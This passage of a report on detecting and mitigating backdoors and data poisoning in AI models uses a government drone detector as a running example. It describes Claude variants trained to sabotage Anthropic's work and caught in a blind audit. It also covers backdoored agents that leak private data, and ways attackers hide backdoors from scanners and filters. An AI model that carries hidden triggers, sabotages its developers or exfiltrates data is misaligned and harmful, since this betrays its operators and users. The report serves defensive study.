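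Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, works best when a backdoor produces a fixed response, and hasn't been adapted to models that handle images, according to the company's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor triggered by a meaning instead of a phrase: the user seeming obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used simple sampling, not the whole scanner, but the scanner can't rank a trigger that never appears in the output.

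### Probes on a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. To build one, researchers often average the activations for each of two groups of inputs and use the difference between the averages as a direction. The probe then flags new inputs whose activations lie far along that direction.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes that picked out the inputs on which the Sleeper Agents models would misbehave, with ROC-AUC scores above 0.99. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no, without using the trigger. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* cautions that the method may have worked because the test models were too simple.

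In the TrojAI program, evaluators built probes for 40 language models using examples with and without the trigger, and the average score was 0.935. The score was nearly perfect (0.998) when the attacker had trained the model to produce the bad text immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when that text could appear anywhere later in the answer.

A probe can also miss a backdoor if it tests for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar backdoors and separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but its researchers knew the triggers and could compare the two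 groups directly.

A probe can't find a backdoor before deployment unless a tester happens to supply the trigger. It is more useful as an alarm on a running system, where the attacker supplies the trigger. The drone agency could try a probe on its detector, though the studies here used language models.

### A blind audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

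The researcher classified all five models correctly. The automated agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three sabotage models. The agent had caught the other two in individual conversations, but the averages obscured this evidence because even the harmless models sometimes behaved oddly. An agency that runs automated tests should therefore have someone read the worst examples as well as the summary score.

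Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case in some ways. They hadn't trained the models to hide their sabotage, and the models sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The auditor also knew what kind of misbehavior to look for and could create realistic situations in which it might appear. If the sabotage depended on a secret trigger, the auditor would probably never create the situation that sets it off.

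| Method | What the tester needs | Result on backdoored or sabotaging models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best TrojAI detectors for language models (Reese and colleagues) | The weights | Perfect ranking for reliable backdoors; close to guessing for weaker ones in the worst case | A persistent problem across the program |
| TrojAI probes (Reese and colleagues) | The weights and examples with the trigger | Average ROC-AUC of 0.935 | Depend on where the tester sets the alarm |
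| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13, in the fixed-response test |
| Audit with a human reviewer (Treutlein and colleagues) | The ability to run the model in realistic situations, and an expert's time | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

An agency that uses a hosted model doesn't have the weights, so the audit is the only one of these methods it could use. The drone agency has its detector's weights, but most of these tools work only on language models, so it would have to start with the image methods from TrojAI.

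### Are real backdoors clumsier than the worst case?

A reasonable reply to the theorem is that real attackers poison some data and hope it works, rather than building signature checks into neural networks. The resulting backdoors are often sloppy. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many respond to fragments of their trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This makes a trigger far easier to guess than the number of possible phrases suggests.

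A theoretical argument in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also supports this reply. An attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on training examples depends on the training program to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the program can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same program and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

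Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules that determined which lists of 16 numbers were triggers. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. The harder rule used all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. The attacker's models memorized many of their training examples under this rule, but both their models and the defender's did no better than chance on new lists.

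The drone contractor's workers affect the detector only through labels, so they almost certainly can't plant a cryptographically protected backdoor. The publisher of the base model can, because it can write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and Kaneko's proof covers neither case. The proof also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which the agency lacks before an attack. In Kaneko's tests, an existing trigger-inversion tool supplied good enough examples when the trigger combined up to about eight secret phrases, but became unreliable beyond that.

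Cryptographic backdoors are also awkward to use. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers and reports that checking the signature takes a lot of computation. The drone agency's camera is another obstacle, because a signature has to arrive with nearly every bit correct, and someone who paints a roof can't control the exact pixels a moving drone records in changing light. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make a trigger more tolerant of noise. Even so, a language model is an easier target because the attacker can type the exact characters.

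The reply is therefore convincing for labelers and for people who plant text on the web. It is weaker for publishers, and it doesn't account for attackers who learn how the detectors work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that reads part of the trigger from a language model's weights without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. Khilar then played an attacker who knew which layers the method examined and kept the backdoor out of them, and the method failed on all 16 models built this way. In eight of these, Khilar filled the untouched layers with random noise as a disguise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

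Published detection rates are a fair guide to how well scanners work against an attacker who doesn't adapt. But a capable attacker can download the same scanners the agency uses, adjust the backdoor until none of them detects it, and then publish the model.

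## Which measures lower the risk of poisoning even though none rules it out?

The drone agency can make a backdoor in its detector harder to plant and limit the harm if someone uses one, but it can't certify that the detector has none. Every available measure misses some kind of poison, so which measures the agency should use depends on who supplies the data and how much harm a missed truck would cause.

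*AI Data Security* (May 2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, contains the US government's general advice. It lists ten practices, such as tracking provenance, signing data and controlling access, most of which SP 800-53 already covers. To counter poisoning, it recommends that organizations check a dataset before taking it in, look for anomalies, clean the data before every training run and combine several models. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies to review the guidance but doesn't make it mandatory.

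### Choosing and quarantining sources

Under SR-3 and SR-5, the agency can limit whose data it accepts and put each new batch in quarantine, a separate store that the training program can't read. The delay is useful because a contractor may report bad labels a few weeks after sending them. A month in quarantine leaves the drone agency with only a slightly older detector. Neither step reliably stops poison from a trusted source that an attacker has secretly compromised.

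NSA, CISA, FBI and partners advise against storing suspicious data at all. Keeping a sealed copy seems better, since investigators may need it to find out who sent the data and what a model could have learned from it. For data from the open web, the agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule also discards good pictures that appear on only one. The agencies advise organizations that can't check web data properly to avoid it for now.

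Deliberately harmful web pages already reach training data without anyone breaking into a system. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and one, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. The paper found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, and one maze page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. That is a tiny amount, and these tools aim to waste resources or degrade models rather than plant backdoors.

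### Checking and filtering the data

Under SI-10, input validation can include a program that removes suspicious examples before training. Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering process, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters mostly checked format. Adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised the share of maze pages that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%.

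Filters built to find poison do better against some attacks. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes one for spoken commands that removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and at most 8% of the good recordings. If a filter for images did as well on the drone contractor's 5,000 frames, it would leave about two of the 90 bad ones and discard up to 390 good ones. The discarded frames might well include the rare boats the agency most needs. A large attack can survive even a good filter. In one speech test, removing 99% of the poison still left 54 recordings, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply.

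Other poison is much harder to filter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 good ones. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and even the most promising setting missed more than half of them.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to poison training data without leaving visible signs. The researchers told a language model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that seemed to favor the subject. Models trained on the remaining answers still developed the preference. Two filters, one based on word frequencies and the other on a language model's judgment, caught every example of a simpler poison marked by an odd keyword, but neither caught more than 6% of the *Phantom Transfer* examples,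 even when the researchers explained the attack to the judging model.

This attack needs a large share of the training data to be poisoned, though. In the main tests, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. An agency that takes only a small part of its data from any one supplier should be fairly safe from it.

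NSA, CISA, FBI and partners also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison. That should weaken an attack that depends on the poison's share of the data. But adding clean data did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and it strengthened the one in Clarke and colleagues' digit reader. The agency therefore shouldn't count on this measure unless it knows which kind of poison it has.

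Filtering can discard good data even when nobody has attacked. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for captioned pictures that also removes examples from clean datasets, because it can't reliably detect when a dataset contains no poison.

### Restricting who can change training data

Under AC-6 and CM-5, a labeler's account at the drone agency could add labels only to assigned frames. Engineers could read the labels but not edit them, and someone else would have to release each batch from quarantine. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners recommend a database that keeps every earlier version, with each revision signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the engineers should stop and audit the database.

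The agency could also have the contractor cap how many frames each worker may label. With 100 workers and 5,000 frames, the cap could be 50. That might stop a single malicious worker from planting a backdoor in the detector if the backdoor takes more than 50 bad examples, as backdoors generally did in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues.

No published study seems to measure how much poisoning these restrictions prevent. They are still worth having because they make the logs more useful after an incident and have few drawbacks beyond some inconvenience. They don't stop two workers who cooperate, or anyone who stages a scene for the drone.

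### Training many models and taking a vote

Some training methods guarantee that a small amount of poisoned data can't change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one for models that classify images.

The trainer splits the training data into a chosen number of parts, say 100. A hash of each training example determines which part it goes into, so adding one example never moves another. The trainer trains a separate model on each part. To classify a new image, all 100 models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

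Suppose 70 models answer "truck" and 30 answer "shed". An attacker who adds one poisoned example affects only one part, and therefore only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from truck to shed, which narrows the lead of 40 by two. After 19 such examples the vote is 51 to 49, and truck still wins. A twentieth could produce a tie. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the number of added examples that can't change the result is

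$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With a vote of 70 to 30 and $t = 1$, this gives 19.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, even for an image with a trigger. It shows only that the vote would have had the same winner without the 19 examples, so "truck" may still be wrong. It also requires training to produce exactly the same model from the same data each time, so the trainer has to fix the random seed and the order of the examples.

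Altering an existing example does more damage than adding one, because the altered version may have a different hash and move to another part, so it can affect two models. A vote of 70 to 30 therefore withstands 19 added examples but only 9 altered ones.

Levine and Feizi have a stronger version against attackers who can change only labels. Every model is trained on all the images but uses the labels for only its own part. The division into parts depends only on the images, so a changed label affects only one model. Each model is also much more accurate because it learns from every image. The table gives their results on 39,209 pictures of traffic signs.

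| What the attacker can change | Parts | Accuracy | Changes that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Images and labels | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Labels only | 50 | 97.1% | 25 |
| Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

In the first version, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 100 reduced both accuracy and protection. At 100 parts, each model had only about 390 pictures from which to learn 43 kinds of sign, so the models often disagreed and the winning margins shrank.

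The drone agency would have the same problem. To withstand 90 bad labels, it would need at least 181 models, even if they all agreed. Each model would learn from the labels on about 28 frames. The agency would also have to adapt the method to a detector, for example by deciding when two models' boxes count as the same vote.

Later methods give more protection without adding models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second vote between the two leading classes, which raised the share of images whose answers were both correct and guaranteed by up to 3 to 4 percentage points. For changed labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes stronger guarantees with far fewer models, at least for very wide networks.

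### Why large models can rarely afford the vote

If a developer split a large language model's training text into 100 parts and trained a separate model on each, every model would be trained on only 1% of the text, and the developer would have to run all 100 for every answer. Researchers have therefore applied this method only to fine-tuning, where each model starts with most of its abilities.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 of the 50,000 training examples, to vote on the right software tool for a request. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change the tool chosen. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

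Training all 500 copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but a single response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the response time but require much more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers, responses were about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median protection fell to 163 examples.

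A vote among models can also give more protection than it guarantees. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the examples that teach a model which answers people prefer. The attack worked up to 48.9% of the time on a single model but at most 5.73% on a vote of 20 models.

However, all 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so if that model already had a backdoor, its trigger could change every vote at once. The advice from NSA, CISA, FBI and partners to combine "multiple, distinct AI models" has a similar weakness, since three detectors trained on the same bad labels may all miss the same trucks.

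### Monitoring the model in use

An attacker eventually has to use the trigger, so monitoring under SI-4 may catch it. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners advise watching a model's inputs and outputs, and consider abrupt, dramatic changes more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones. That rule suits an attack on the whole model, but a rarely used trigger, such as one painted truck a month, would not noticeably change any average.

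Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, check each request to a language model separately. Many services already speed up a large model by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that the large and small models give to token $x$, the chance of acceptance is

$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\{p(x),\,q(x)\}$$

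The acceptance rate, the share of the draft model's guesses that the large model accepts, is 100% when the models agree completely. When a trigger makes the large model follow the attacker's instructions, a clean draft model keeps guessing normal text, so the acceptance rate drops. In one test it fell from about 66% to 12%.

When the alarm was set to catch 95% of triggered requests, it also flagged 3% to 10% of ordinary ones, depending on the backdoor. A service with 10,000 requests a day would get roughly 300 to 1,000 false alarms a day. That number is manageable if the service sends the flagged requests to another model, but not if a person has to read each one. The check needs no extra model computation if the service already uses draft models.

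The draft-model check worked well even on a backdoor that made the model write insecure code, with a ROC-AUC of 0.927. For a backdoor that subtly promoted a brand, the score was 0.572, little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues also trained backdoors to fool a known draft model and concluded that hiding a backdoor this way weakens it. But one of their backdoors still worked 92% of the time while the detection score fell to 0.557. A service that uses this check should keep its choice of draft model secret.

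The drone agency needs a check for images, such as the one described in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025). It pastes an easily recognized object, such as a stop sign, at many places in a picture. A normal detector finds the sign almost anywhere, but if a trigger is hiding objects, the detector also misses the sign near the trigger. The method needs no access to the weights, but the detector has to process many altered copies of each picture, so the agency might run it only on selected frames after a flight.

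A simpler option is to run a second detector, built on a different base model and trained on labels from different people, and have analysts review the frames where the two disagree. This roughly doubles the computation, and it fails if both detectors have learned the same mistake.

### Testing by attacking the system

CA-8 covers penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. NIST requires it only in the high baseline, so the drone agency would have to add it. Besides searching the finished detector for backdoors, the testers could try to poison a copy of the training data. They might mislabel 90 frames of trucks with a certain roof, send them through the normal process and see whether anyone notices. The agency would learn how well its own filters and reviewers work on that poison, which is more useful than a published detection rate for a different kind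 of poison. The test takes some staff time and an extra training run, and the testers must make sure the poisoned copy never goes into service.

Tests of the finished model are worse at detecting poisoning that depends on a trigger. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly, a judging model flagged something suspicious in 100% of tests on models whose preference needed no trigger, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questioning did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

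### Limiting what a compromised model can do

The agency can reduce the harm from a backdoor without knowing that it exists. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes AI agents with a backdoor that makes them send private data out through their software tools. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, while the agents' scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%. If an agent has no tool for sending data outside and the network blocks unapproved connections under SC-7, it can't leak data that way even when the backdoor is triggered. AC-6, which requires least privilege, also applies to the agent's account. The agency can also have a person approve each action that is hard to undo, such as deleting files.

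These limits make an agent less useful, and people tend to approve requests without reading them when there are too many. The limits also don't prevent harm from the model's normal output. The drone detector can miss a truck even without network access or tools, so the agency should not rely on it alone. Analysts could check a random sample of frames in which the detector found nothing, and a second sensor could cover the places where a missed truck would matter most.

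### Responding to a discovered backdoor

If an analyst notices that the detector misses trucks with a painted roof, the agency should take the detector out of service, or at least have people check every frame it processes. The agency should also keep the detector's files as evidence and have someone review the footage it has already processed. Every later detector must then pass a test for the known trigger.

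| Response | Best suited to | Main cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the bad data | Poison from a known batch or supplier | A full training run and the loss of some good data | Poison nobody has identified; a backdoor in the base model |
| Fine-tune the backdoor away | A large model that is too expensive to retrain | A short training run and some loss of performance | Other backdoors; a backdoor built to survive |
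| Replace the model | A poisoned base model or an untrustworthy publisher | New tests and usually a new decision by the authorizing official | The same poison, if the agency fine-tunes on the same data; anything the new publisher planted |

Fine-tuning takes little compute, but its effect on backdoors varies a lot. When Souly and colleagues continued training backdoored models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a backdoor that still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model without the backdoor.

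Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore it, hoping that this would remove the original too. In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and the later training removed almost all the rest. With the better of two training methods, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by about 4 percentage points.

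The researchers also tested models with several backdoors, only one of which the defender knew about. An agency is in the same position after finding one trigger. Training away the known backdoor also brought 52 of 60 others below 5%. The other eight did not fall that far, which is a good reason not to declare such a model clean. Even where the behavior had gone, the researchers found traces of the original trigger in a model's internal activity.

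An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist this treatment. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests whether backdoors survive a clean-up on good data followed by further training on code and math. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) explains that one of these attacks chooses its trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task push the model in similar directions, which makes later clean training less likely to undo the backdoor.

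For the drone agency, retraining is the better choice if the poison came from the labeling contractor. The engineers should start from the original base model and leave out everything the responsible worker labeled, including frames that look fine. If they can't identify the worker, they should leave out the whole delivery until someone else relabels it. If the same painted trucks also fool the untouched base model, they need a new base model and should fine-tune it on data they have checked. Fine-tuning the backdoor away makes sense mainly as a stopgap while they retrain, with people still checking the frames.
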